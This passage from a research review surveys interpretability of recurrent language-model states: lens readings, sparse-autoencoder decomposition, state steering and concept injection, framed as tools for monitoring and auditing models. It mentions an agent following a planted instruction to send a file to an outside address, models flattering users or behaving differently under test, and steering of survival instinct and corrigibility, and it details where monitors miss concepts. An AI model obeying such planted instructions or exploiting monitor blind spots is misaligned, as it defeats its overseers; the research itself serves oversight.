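| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.736 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
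| Typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.377 |

The state scored higher than the residual stream in all six families. On multihop prompts, the state's score is equivalent to ranking every concept about eighth out of the whole vocabulary, compared with about eleventh for the residual stream and between fourth and fifth for the two combined. The shuffled state scored close to zero almost everywhere, so the readings depend on what is in the state. The result is weak for poetry, where the score of 0.101 is low and only 0.052 above the control.

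Some of the gaps shrink when a better lens is used on the residual stream. On order of operations, the Jacobian lens reads Mamba-2's residual stream poorly. The tuned lens scores 0.666 there, which reduces the state's lead from 0.335 to 0.129. In every family, reading the state still scores higher than reading the residual stream with the logit, tuned or Jacobian lens.

The joint scores need their own control, because adding a shuffled state to the residual reading raised the score in four of the six families Wang and Reid tested. On association, it doubled from 0.058 to 0.117. Part of the joint gain in the hard families may therefore not come from the state's contents. On multihop prompts, the shuffled state lowered the score to 0.431, so the joint score's rise to 0.679 is convincing.

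A high score for the state doesn't always mean that the state carried the concept from earlier text, because the researchers took the readings in the table after the current token had updated the state. When they read the state just before that update, the results were broadly similar except on typos, where the current token itself writes the correction. The 0.706 for typos therefore mostly reflects what the current token has just added, and the scores for the other families are better evidence of memory.

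In the other Mamba models the state did slightly less well. Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1 and two variants of Mamba-3, a 2026 successor with 1.5 billion parameters, and counted the families in which each reading beat the residual Jacobian lens:

| Model | State beats residual stream | Plain sum beats residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3, first variant | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
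| Mamba-3, second variant | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The state column slightly favors the state lens, because it uses whichever version of the lens did better in each family. The researchers don't claim that every difference is statistically significant, but the direction is consistent across four models.

On multihop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts, the layers where concepts were easiest to read came earlier for the state than for the residual stream. The state's advantage also held in most families when the researchers looked only at the middle half of each network. When they kept only 16 directions that the state and residual lenses had in common, Mamba-2's joint multihop score fell from 0.679 to 0.233, but when they removed those 16 and kept the rest, it was still 0.643. The shared directions have an unusually strong effect on the model's output, but most of the readable concepts lie in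 other directions.

The evidence is thinner for hybrid models. In Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, adding the state to the residual reading helped in four of the six families. But the residual Jacobian lens was itself weak on this model, beating the logit lens in only one family, and the attention cache was not read.

### Concepts that stay readable and concepts that never appear

The scores above come from a single point in each prompt. Wang and Reid also followed individual concepts from token to token to see how long they stay readable. One of their prompts was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly completed with "Canada". The prompt never mentions Seattle, but both lenses detected it at the end of the word "Needle".

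After that, the two readings diverged. In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" stayed first at every token to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top hundred at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first at the last token. A monitor that read only the residual stream would have missed "Seattle" during those three words.

The example is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer. Wang and Reid treat Seattle as the intermediate step, but the answer depends on the state of Washington. The model may have gone directly from the Space Needle to Washington, with "Seattle" as an association that didn't affect the answer.

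A second prompt shows the opposite pattern. Asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, Mamba-2 correctly answered 5. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it never entered the top hundred in the state at any layer. The model may have worked out the month only when it needed it, leaving nothing to carry forward, or the state may have held the month in a form that the lens can't translate. Either way, a monitor that read only the state would have missed it. Wang and Reid selected both prompts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common either pattern is.

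### The 80-word list

A more systematic test of persistence used lists of 80 words: 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. At each comma, the researchers counted how many of the words so far were in the lens's top five at one or more layers. They averaged these counts over the last 20 positions and ten lists. With the state lens, the average was 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. With the residual lens in Pythia, it was 2.1.

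Wang and Reid conclude that the recurrent state is an additional store of readable content, and their results support this within each Mamba model. The state yielded roughly ten times as many earlier words as the residual stream of the same model. The residual stream's own count equals the width of the range they report for the state and residual stream combined, about 0.8 words for Mamba-1 and 0.5 for Mamba-2.

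These results don't show that a recurrent model's memory is more readable than a transformer's, because Pythia keeps its record of the list in the attention cache, which nobody read. The 2.1 words come from the residual stream, which doesn't need to hold the whole list because a transformer can look back at any entry. Pythia scores higher when we compare only residual streams. A fair test would fit a Jacobian lens to Pythia's cached keys and values, as Wang and Reid did with the states. Pythia models are much better at copying text, so we have good reason to expect that the cache holds more of the list, though it may not be easy to read with a lens.

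The number of layers affects the count too, since each extra layer gives a word another chance to reach the top five. When Wang and Reid included all 63 layers of Mamba-2 instead of 23, the count rose from 3.1 to 6.7. In Mamba-1, a similar increase raised it from 0.3 to 7.5. Pythia has only 32 layers. The number of layers probably isn't the whole explanation, because Mamba-3 reached 5.9 with 23 layers, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

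Pythia and the two older Mamba models learned from the same text collection, but Wang and Reid warn that the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models' checkpoints differ in other aspects of training and in competence.

The saved results also include only the number of words recovered, so we can't tell whether the seven or so recovered at the end of the list were the most recent cities or were countries from the beginning. At a comma, the model is about to predict another list item, so some of the recovered words may be guesses that happen to be on the list already. The test would be more informative if it recorded which words were recovered and included a comparison list that the model hadn't seen.

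### Whether one architecture is easier to read

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) provides some evidence, from small four-layer models trained from scratch, that recurrence does not make information easier to read across all tasks. The probes read the residual stream after each layer, so the study concerns where in the network a running result becomes readable rather than what the recurrent state contains.

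The models had to keep track of one of three things as they read a sequence. In the parity task, it was whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. In the permutation task, it was the current order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations. In the bracket task, it was how many brackets were still open. The table gives average probe accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

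| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Permutation | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Brackets | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jiang describes the two architectures as swapping roles between tasks. On parity, the result becomes readable mostly at the last layer in Mamba, but gradually across layers in the transformer. On brackets, it is almost completely readable at the first layer in the transformer, while Mamba builds it up gradually. Fine-tuned versions of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M show the same contrast over many more layers.

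The shape of the curve swaps, but the ranking is less clear-cut. The transformer is ahead in the middle layers on parity and at the first layer on brackets, while Mamba is ahead from the third layer on permutations. On parity, the four transformer runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 at the third layer, so the transformer's lead there is uncertain. The task affects the score much more than the architecture does. Mamba's score at the first layer is 0.11 on parity and 0.81 on brackets, a bigger difference than any between the two architectures at the same layer.

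This pattern is evidence against the idea that one architecture is always easier to read, but an auditor can't use it to predict what will happen on a new task. Jiang tried to derive a general rule from it and recorded predictions for three more tasks before training the models. None of the three predictions held for both architectures, and Jiang now presents the pattern as the motivation for the study rather than as a finding.

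Comparing finished models can make a difference in task accuracy look like an effect of architecture, as Jiang found. In early runs with 1.4-billion-parameter models, a probe for the most recent open bracket scored 0.81 on Mamba and near chance on Pythia, but the two models had also reached different levels of accuracy on the task. When Jiang compared them at matched accuracy, the probe scored between 0.84 and 0.87 on both. Wang and Reid did not match accuracy in their comparison of Mamba and Pythia.

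### What a reading leaves open

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name only single-token concepts. Wang and Reid scored only concepts of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, but the results on recurrent states don't use them. This limit matters a good deal for oversight. If an agent has read an instruction to send a file to an outside address once the user logs off, the lens might show "send", "file" and "log", but not how they fit together or whether the model is going to follow the instruction. The lens also can't name account numbers or many company names, because they take up several tokens.

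If the lens doesn't find a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. The lens averages Jacobians over many passages, and the average is informative only where the passages agree. Wang and Reid measured the similarity between Jacobians from different passages in Mamba-2's residual stream, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway up and 0.54 near the top, so an early layer could easily hold concepts that the lens misses.

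Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a clear case of this in a different kind of model, Ouro, a transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. A lens aimed at the model's final output showed only punctuation during the first three passes. Separate lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onwards. The first lens missed this content because it couldn't carry it across the boundary between passes.

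For the same reason, no lens can measure a model's total memory. The word-list counts depend heavily on the method. When Wang and Reid instead described each translated state as a sum of up to 25 word directions, the count rose from 7.5 to 18.7 words in Mamba-1 and from 6.7 to 18.6 in Mamba-2. These counts don't measure how many words the models could have repeated, because the test never asked them to repeat any. In Claude's residual stream, the part that Gurnee and colleagues could express with a few word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activity. The rest may include much that affects behaviour without corresponding to a word.

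Even a correct reading doesn't show what the model is doing with the concept. Wang and Reid told models to concentrate on a concept, or to suppress it, during another task. The concept was among the top five words read from Mamba-2's state 15% of the time when the model was told to concentrate on it and 17% when told to suppress it. For Pythia's residual stream, the figure was 4% in both cases. In these small models, the reading shows at most that the concept is present.

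To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers often delete the direction that a probe has found and see whether performance drops. Jiang shows why this can mislead. Suppose a layer stores the same yes-or-no answer in two numbers, and the probe finds the first. Deleting that number leaves the answer intact in the second. Performance will drop if later layers use the first number, but not if they use the second. Since the answer is still in the layer either way, the result can't establish whether the model needed it.

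The problem is easy to detect by training a new probe after the deletion. In a small Mamba trained on parity, the new probe was 98.8% accurate, compared with 98.7% before the deletion. Jiang therefore kept deleting directions and retraining the probe, up to 256 times in the pretrained models. On parity, Mamba-130M lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy and Pythia-160M lost 71%, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. Both models evidently relied on the information the probes had detected, although a probe could still recover some of it in most of the runs.

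Wang and Reid made much smaller deletions from the recurrent state. They removed up to ten word directions per layer and token in the middle half of Mamba-2, and all 37 answers that had been correct stayed correct. By Jiang's reasoning, the model may still use the concepts in its state, because the same content may have survived in other directions.

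## Separating the state into individual writes

A lens turns a whole state into one ranked list of words. If the list contains "Alice", "Bob", "admin" and "guest", the auditor still doesn't know who has which role. To find out, the auditor has to separate the state into the items the model stored, which is difficult because of how recurrent layers store them.

### How stored items overlap

Each number in a Gated DeltaNet state is the sum of contributions from all surviving writes. Those contributions can't be recovered from the sum alone, since 10 could be 7 + 3 or 12 − 2. The model can still look up an item with a query, but the lookup is exact only if all the other keys are at right angles to that item's key.

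Keys made of d numbers can point in at most d directions at right angles to one another. A layer that stores more than d associations will therefore make retrieval errors, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains. The keys in Qwen3.5-0.8B have 128 numbers and the layer writes at every token, so a paragraph of text is enough to exceed this limit. For a memory that adds writes without erasing any, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that the ratio of noise to signal in a lookup is roughly the number of stored pairs divided by the length of the key. With 128-number keys, the ratio is about 0.5 after 64 pairs and 2 after 256.

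A larger state removes only part of this noise. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the retrieval error into one part that shrinks as the memory grows and another that depends on how similar the stored items' representations are. Records for two customers with nearly the same name could still interfere in a very large state.

Overlap also depends on what the model has learned to write. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained very small models to recall key-value pairs. A Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution recalled 32 pairs with 98% accuracy. When they trained such a model on only four pairs followed by irrelevant tokens, accuracy fell to chance, even at the shortest length they tried. An attention model solved the same task perfectly because later tokens can't overwrite its cached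 entries.

The recurrent model had enough room for four pairs, so Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference. They think the model hadn't learned to keep the irrelevant tokens out of its state. Varying the distance between the pairs and the question during training raised accuracy above 80% in seven of ten runs, with no change to the architecture. An observer may therefore find many useless writes in the state of a poorly trained model.

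### Unpacking the state of a small Mamba

Koren and colleagues could read stored pairs out of their small Mamba models because the models had learned a procedure for compressing pairs that can be run in reverse. To find the procedure, the researchers stripped Mamba down to one layer without gates or nonlinear functions. It stores a pair as follows:

1. The embedding matrix compresses each word into a short code. (Before this, a word is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a single 1 in it.)
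2. The convolution places each word's code next to the code of the word before it, so that a value arrives together with its key.
3. A second matrix compresses the key's code further.
4. The layer multiplies every number in the value's code by every number in the key's code, and adds the resulting matrix to the state.

To answer a question, the model compresses the queried key in the same way and multiplies the state by the compressed key. This gives roughly the code of the right value, which the unembedding turns into a word. Doing this for every key in the vocabulary at once decompresses the whole state into a table of all keys against all values. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a standard data structure that stores each value under a short code computed from its key.

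An invented example with three keys, three values and codes of two numbers shows how this works. Let the codes for the keys be A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (−0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, −1), and the codes for the values red = (0.6, 0.8), green = (0.6, −0.8) and blue = (−1, 0). The text pairs A with red and B with green. The two writes and their sum are:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Write for A and red, top row | 0.48 | 0.36 |
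| Write for A and red, bottom row | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Write for B and green, top row | −0.48 | 0.36 |
| Write for B and green, bottom row | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| State, top row | 0 | 0.72 |
| State, bottom row | 1.28 | 0 |

Nothing about the four numbers in the state suggests A, B, red or green. To test A against red, we multiply the state by A's code, which gives (0.432, 1.024), and then multiply that by red's code, which gives 0.6 × 0.432 + 0.8 × 1.024 ≈ 1.08. Doing the same for every combination gives the decompressed table:

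| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1.08 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| green | −0.56 | 1.08 | −0.43 |
| blue | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.72 |

Both stored pairs stand out. But C and blue also score 0.72, although neither was in the text, because the codes for three words overlap when each code has only two numbers. The false entries shrink with longer codes, but an auditor who decompresses a crowded state could still see pairs that the model never read.

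Trained models don't use such tidy codes. A model can rotate its internal coordinates without changing any output, so the embedding matrix alone may not undo the compression. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied together all the weights leading from a word to its query, and did the same for the weights leading from the state to an output word. These products stay the same under any such rotation, so they undo the compression whichever coordinates the model has learned.

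Decompression is harder in a language model because a middle layer writes keys and values that earlier layers have already transformed, and these may not correspond to single words. In pretrained Mamba-2 models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, the researchers measured recall from ordinary prompts and found that it fell as the number of pairs grew. This fits their theory, but it isn't evidence that the same decompression would work on those models' states.

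### Components with the shape of a write

When nobody knows what the stored items are, researchers can try to learn them from data using a sparse autoencoder, which has a dictionary of components. Its encoder gives each component a coefficient and sets all but a few to zero. Its decoder multiplies each component by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the sum is close to the original activity. Researchers then label a component by looking at the texts that activate it.

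Most sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream, so their components are vectors. A vector can't replace a write in Gated DeltaNet, because the write is a matrix that a later query has to look up by its key. One workaround is to flatten the 128 by 128 state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on it. Each component can then be reshaped into a matrix, but that matrix may mix as many as 128 separate writes.

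In WriteSAE, Young instead requires every component to be the product of a key part and a value part, the same compact form as the model's own writes. Young ran 5,000 web passages through Qwen3.5-0.8B and trained dictionaries of 2,048 components on the states of individual heads, with 32 components active at a time. The restricted components reconstructed the state with at most about 8% more error than unrestricted ones in layers 1 and 9, but with 75% more error in layer 17.

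Of the components Young describes, one responds to punctuation next to list numbers, another to fragments of names the text has just introduced, and a third to the continuation of factual passages. These examples show that a component can have a recognisable function, though none is close to being a component for "this is a test".

The components are trained to reconstruct the whole state, so they need not resemble individual writes. In the head that Young studied most closely, 222 components pointed at least partly in the direction of the model's writes, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Another 94 were active but showed almost no resemblance. Young had to insert such components into the running model to find out whether they could function as writes.

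### The replacement test

The test takes a token at which the sparse autoencoder is active, picks the component with the largest coefficient, and runs the model under three conditions:

1. Remove the model's write from the state and insert the component, scaled by its coefficient.
2. Remove the write and insert nothing.
3. Remove the write and insert a random component with the same coefficient.

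Young compared the model's final next-token probabilities in each case with those of the untouched model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The table gives the median divergence under each condition:

| Model and layer | Positions | Component | Deletion | Random | Component beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
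| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned component beat deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The random component did worse than deletion, so the direction of the inserted matrix matters, not just its presence. The result also held across the 15 heads in layer 9 with active components, where the average was 89.3% and the lowest was 82.6%.

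A component that beats deletion contains useful information about the write, but the model's predictions may still be far from the original ones. Compared with deletion, inserting the component reduced the median divergence by only about a quarter in layer 1 and less than a third in layer 17, though it reduced it by 63% in layer 9.

The size of these effects is also uncertain. In a separate test on the same layer-9 head, Young deleted every firing of the 222 better-aligned components, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.005 bits per token. That is hard to reconcile with a median divergence of 1.09 from deleting a single write. The ranking of the three conditions is better supported than the measured effect sizes.

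A simpler method, an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one extra step, did just as well as WriteSAE on Gated DeltaNet. Young trained the autoencoder on the flattened state, took its reconstruction, and kept only the single key-value product that accounted for most of it. This replacement beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, against 91.25% for WriteSAE. In an early comparison on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, at 82.9% against 76.3%.

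Components resembled the model's own writes less in Mamba-2 than in Gated DeltaNet. Young attributes this to Mamba-2 making a diagonal update instead of writing a key-value product. But Boesch and Wee give Mamba-2's update as a product of two vectors, like the write in Gated DeltaNet. If they are right, the difference must have another cause, such as the models' gates or training.

### Predicting what a write will do

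Replacement shows that a component can stand in for a write, but not which words the write makes more likely. Young derived a formula for this. Suppose we add a component with key part w and value part v to the state at strength ε. A word's logit is the score that the model gives it before converting scores into probabilities. At a later token, the word's logit changes by about

Δℓ ≈ ε × G × ⟨w, q⟩ × ⟨v, u⟩

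where the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. G is the product of all the gates in between, so it measures how much of the addition survives. The query at the later token is q, and u is the word's row in the unembedding. If the query is at right angles to w, the logit doesn't change at all, however strong the component.

The derivation compares a run that includes the addition with one that doesn't. Both runs make the same later writes in this head, so those cancel out, leaving only the fading and erasing of the added component. If later keys barely overlap with w, the erasing is negligible and only the fading from the gates matters. The value part also passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the output, which the formula treats as a change of scale and includes in G.

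In the layer-9 head, Young tested 50 components at four strengths, each on 500 prompts. The median R² was 0.98, so the formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured changes. The formula held for the top-ranked words but not for the rest of the vocabulary. By the fiftieth-ranked word, R² had dropped to about 0.05.

The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted G to the measurements, with one number for each combination of prompt, component and word. That makes a close match much easier to achieve. In a harder test, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given word's logit, and wrote it into the state at one position. The logit moved the right way in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and actual size of the change was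 only 0.16. An auditor could use the formula to guess which words a write favours, but not to calculate how strongly. (Young also used such directions to change the text that the model generates.)

### Where the method fails

Only 316 of the 2,048 components in the main layer-9 dictionary were active on held-out text. A different rule for choosing the active components left only 16 unused, but it needed about 1,142 at a time instead of 32. An auditor can look through 32 components per token, but with more than a thousand, the state is hardly easier to read than before.

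Replacement also failed in a larger model. Young trained a dictionary in the same way on one head of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and its components beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance. In an appendix, Young reports a rate above 89% at every size of Qwen3.5, which contradicts this result. Poor reconstruction didn't cause the failure, because the squared error was about a quarter of that for the smaller model. Young concludes that reconstructing a state and matching its individual writes become separate problems in larger models, and suggests training the components to match writes directly.

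The test covered only one head in the 4-billion-parameter model, so others might do better. This failure is still the most serious one for oversight, because Qwen4-Max has 600 times as many parameters as that model. The median similarity between components and the model's writes also fell as the models grew, from 0.26 in the smallest Qwen3.5 to 0.15 at 4 billion parameters and 0.09 at 27 billion.

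A component can closely resemble the model's writes and still fail the replacement test, so an auditor can't skip the test on the basis of resemblance. In DeltaNet, an older relative of Gated DeltaNet without the gate that fades the state, the best-aligned components had a median similarity of 0.997 to the model's writes, yet components from that dictionary beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to the lack of fading in DeltaNet's state, which led the components to learn the average direction of all past writes instead of what any particular token had added. In RWKV-7, components beat deletion 45.3% of the time.

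The logit formula didn't carry over either. Its R² was −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which means it predicted worse than assuming the average change every time. Young expects that Mamba-2 will need a new formula that accounts for its different gates. Different gates can't explain the failure on the larger Qwen model, which uses the same kind of layer as the small one.

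### Components that change with the seed

The remaining problem is what a component represents. Young trained the same dictionary three times on the same head, changing only the random seed used to start training. Each run produced similar numbers of each type of component, but fewer than 1% of the individual components had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Sparse autoencoders on transformers share part of this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their components, compared with 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the components in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run can miss components an auditor would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose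 counted two components as the same if their similarity was at least 0.7. Young used a stricter threshold, which accounts for part of the gap between the two sets of figures.

Unstable components aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the components reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable tenth changed from run to run but always covered much the same region of the model's activity, which each run described with a different set of axes. Longer training reduced the unstable share but didn't eliminate it.

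Something similar may be happening in recurrent states. Very few of Young's components reappear, yet they beat deletion about 90% of the time in the small model, so many different dictionaries must work about equally well. If those dictionaries also cover the same region, an auditor could report on the region and ignore the choice of axes. Young matched components one at a time, which can't show whether the dictionaries cover the same region. The two cases may also differ, because the unstable components in GPT-2 had little effect on the model's predictions.

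An auditor can still draw a narrow conclusion from a component that changes with the seed. If inserting it at a given token preserves the model's predictions much better than deletion does, it captures part of what the model wrote there, even if another run wouldn't have found it. But a list of components isn't an inventory of what the state contains. If no component responds to signs of a test, training with another seed might produce one that does. Two auditors who train their own dictionaries also can't compare findings component by component. They could share one saved dictionary, which would also let them track a single model over time, but both would miss whatever it leaves out.

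Training several dictionaries also guards against labels that merely sound convincing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, automatic labelling still gave some components high scores. Few of those components recurred across seeds, which showed that the scores were misleading. An auditor can run the same check on a WriteSAE component with a persuasive label, but more than 99% of WriteSAE components would fail it at Young's threshold.

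## Steering a model by editing its state

Replacing one write to the state can change a model's next prediction, but an overseer usually wants a larger change, such as making a model stop flattering its user or act as if it were not under test. The usual way to steer a transformer is to add a vector to the residual stream at every token it generates. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues hypothesised that recurrent models would be easier to steer because their state is compressed. A recurrent layer also computes each state from the previous one, so a single edit should carry forward to later tokens.

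### How long one edit lasts

An edit to the state fades the same way the model's own writes do. The gates shrink it at every token, and in Gated DeltaNet, later writes with overlapping keys also erase part of it.

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, tested whether this fading matters when adapting pretrained Mamba models to new tasks. In one method, they trained a new initial state, which amounts to a single edit before the first token. In the other, they trained an offset and added its effect to the layer's output at every token, so the gates never shrank it. The single edit was useful, but the repeated offset did better on all four datasets. It scored 57.4% against 51.8% on Spider, where the model writes database queries, and averaged 78.5 against 77.4 on GLUE.

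Transformers can also be edited in a lasting way. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) let a transformer read its prompt, then edited the cached keys and values at one position in every layer before it began to answer. They computed the edit by comparing prompts whose examples included worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the edit raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering of the residual stream left it at 74.2%. On grade-school mathematics, the same method lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%.

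In a transformer, no gate shrinks an edited cache entry, although later queries may give it little weight. So if recurrent models are easier to steer, the reason must be something other than how long an edit lasts.

### Adding the difference between two sets of prompts

Paulo and colleagues called their method state steering. It adapts a technique that others had developed for the residual stream:

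1. Collect pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which one prompt ends with the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other ends with the opposite answer.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the state at the answer letter.
3. Average the states for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
4. Multiply this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and add it to the state. A negative number should suppress the behaviour.

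The prompts covered seven behaviours relevant to safety, including sycophancy, refusal, survival instinct and corrigibility (whether the model accepts being changed). The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV for chat, and first steered both through the residual stream.

Steering worked on the recurrent models, but often less well than on transformers. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM, the transformer trained on the same text. For several behaviours, steering had almost no effect on either model. Steering also affected RWKV less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, though its effects on RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer. RWKV and Llama 2 are less closely matched than Mamba and BTLM because their training differed in more ways.

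Steering through the state also worked in both recurrent models. Adding it to residual steering increased the effect only slightly, and for survival instinct in Mamba it slightly weakened the response. For every behaviour, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the two edits overlap, because changing the residual stream already alters what later layers write to their states.

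Multiple-choice questions can't show how long an edit lasts, since the model gives only one short answer. The researchers also asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added a steering vector to the state once, at the last token before the response. They computed the vector from a single pair of instructions. Subtracting the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" gave a vector that produced a story in French. A vector for the style of a text message produced a chatty message about new headphones at strength 1, and only "U ok?" at strength 2.

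The French story is weaker evidence that the edit persists than it seems. Once the model has written a few French words, they become part of its input, and language models tend to continue in the language of the text so far. The edit may therefore have faded after one sentence without any visible change in the output. To test this, researchers could measure the edit's remaining effect on the state at each token, or replace the first French sentence with an English one and see which language the model continues in.

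### Exchanging one concept for another

The vectors above shift a general tendency. An auditor may instead want to change one concept, for example by replacing "Canada" with "Brazil" in what the model is working out. Wang and Reid did this with the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word a direction in the state. They tried two main methods.

Coordinate exchange comes from the original work on the lens. It measures how strongly the state points in each of the two words' directions, and swaps the two values. If the state scores 3 for "Canada" and 1 for "Brazil", it scores 1 and 3 afterwards. But scores can also be negative, and then the swap may push the wrong way. Wang and Reid's own method, sign-guarded steering, avoids this. If a is the direction for the original word and b the direction for the new one, both of length 1, the edited state is

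x + |x · a| (b − a)

where x · a is the state's score for the original word. The absolute value guarantees that the edit never pushes the state away from the new word and towards the old one. An invented example, with the two directions at right angles, shows the difference:

| | Score for "Canada" | Score for "Brazil" |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | −2 | 1 |
| After coordinate exchange | 1 | −2 |
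| After sign-guarded steering | −4 | 3 |

Here the exchange makes "Canada" stronger than "Brazil", the reverse of what the auditor intended.

Both methods work on the residual stream too. Wang and Reid applied the edits to layers in the middle half of each network and at every token of the prompt, so their experiments don't test the hypothesis that one edit is enough.

### Making a model say a chosen word

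In the simplest test, the model saw a few examples such as "Name a fruit" followed by "Grape", and then had to name a country, an instrument or a member of some other category. Wang and Reid picked a member of that category that wasn't among the model's ten most likely next words and tried to steer the model towards it. They counted an edit as successful if the chosen word reached the top five. They call this test "verbal report", though the model is answering an ordinary question, not describing its own internal state.

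In Mamba-2, coordinate exchange succeeded in 114 of 335 trials when applied to the residual stream and the state together. Sign-guarded steering succeeded in 333. The other recurrent models showed similar gains:

| Model | Exchange, both | Sign-guarded, both | Sign-guarded, residual stream only | Sign-guarded, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 87% | 77% |
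| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 98% | 91% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 21% | 100% | 97% | 79% |

The state-only column is good evidence that the state affects the model's output. In Mamba-2, random edits of the same size never succeeded. Reversing the edit's direction also never succeeded, and it lowered the chosen word's rank in all 335 trials. A much smaller edit of fixed size put the word in the top five in only 49 trials but improved its rank in 332.

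Taking the absolute value matters most when editing the state. Edits to Mamba-2's state succeeded 258 times with it and never without it. The two rules differ only where the state's score for the original word is negative, so negative scores must be common. In the residual stream, the rule without the absolute value sometimes worked better. On the transformer Pythia, it succeeded in all 399 trials, while sign-guarded steering succeeded in 298.

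Editing only the state was less successful than editing only the residual stream in every recurrent model, and the best result on the transformer was perfect. These results don't support the idea that a state is easier to steer than a residual stream. Wang and Reid make no claim about which method needs the smaller edit, because edit sizes also differed between methods.

Two edits that work separately can also interfere with each other when combined. In one Mamba-1 trial, the model would have answered "Canada", and the edits were meant to make it answer "Brazil", which initially ranked 20th. Sign-guarded steering raised "Brazil" to first place when applied to the residual stream and to second place when applied to the state. When both edits were applied together, "Brazil" fell to 11,560th place and the model's top prediction was the fragment "b". An auditor who combines edits therefore has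 to test the combination as well as each edit separately.

### Asking a model what was put into its state

Wang and Reid also tested whether a model could name a concept they had inserted. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought and asked the model whether it detected one. During the question, they added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the state, at eight times the average size of the normal activity. They then supplied the beginning of the answer, which already stated that the model had detected a thought about a certain word, and checked whether the model's top prediction was the injected word.

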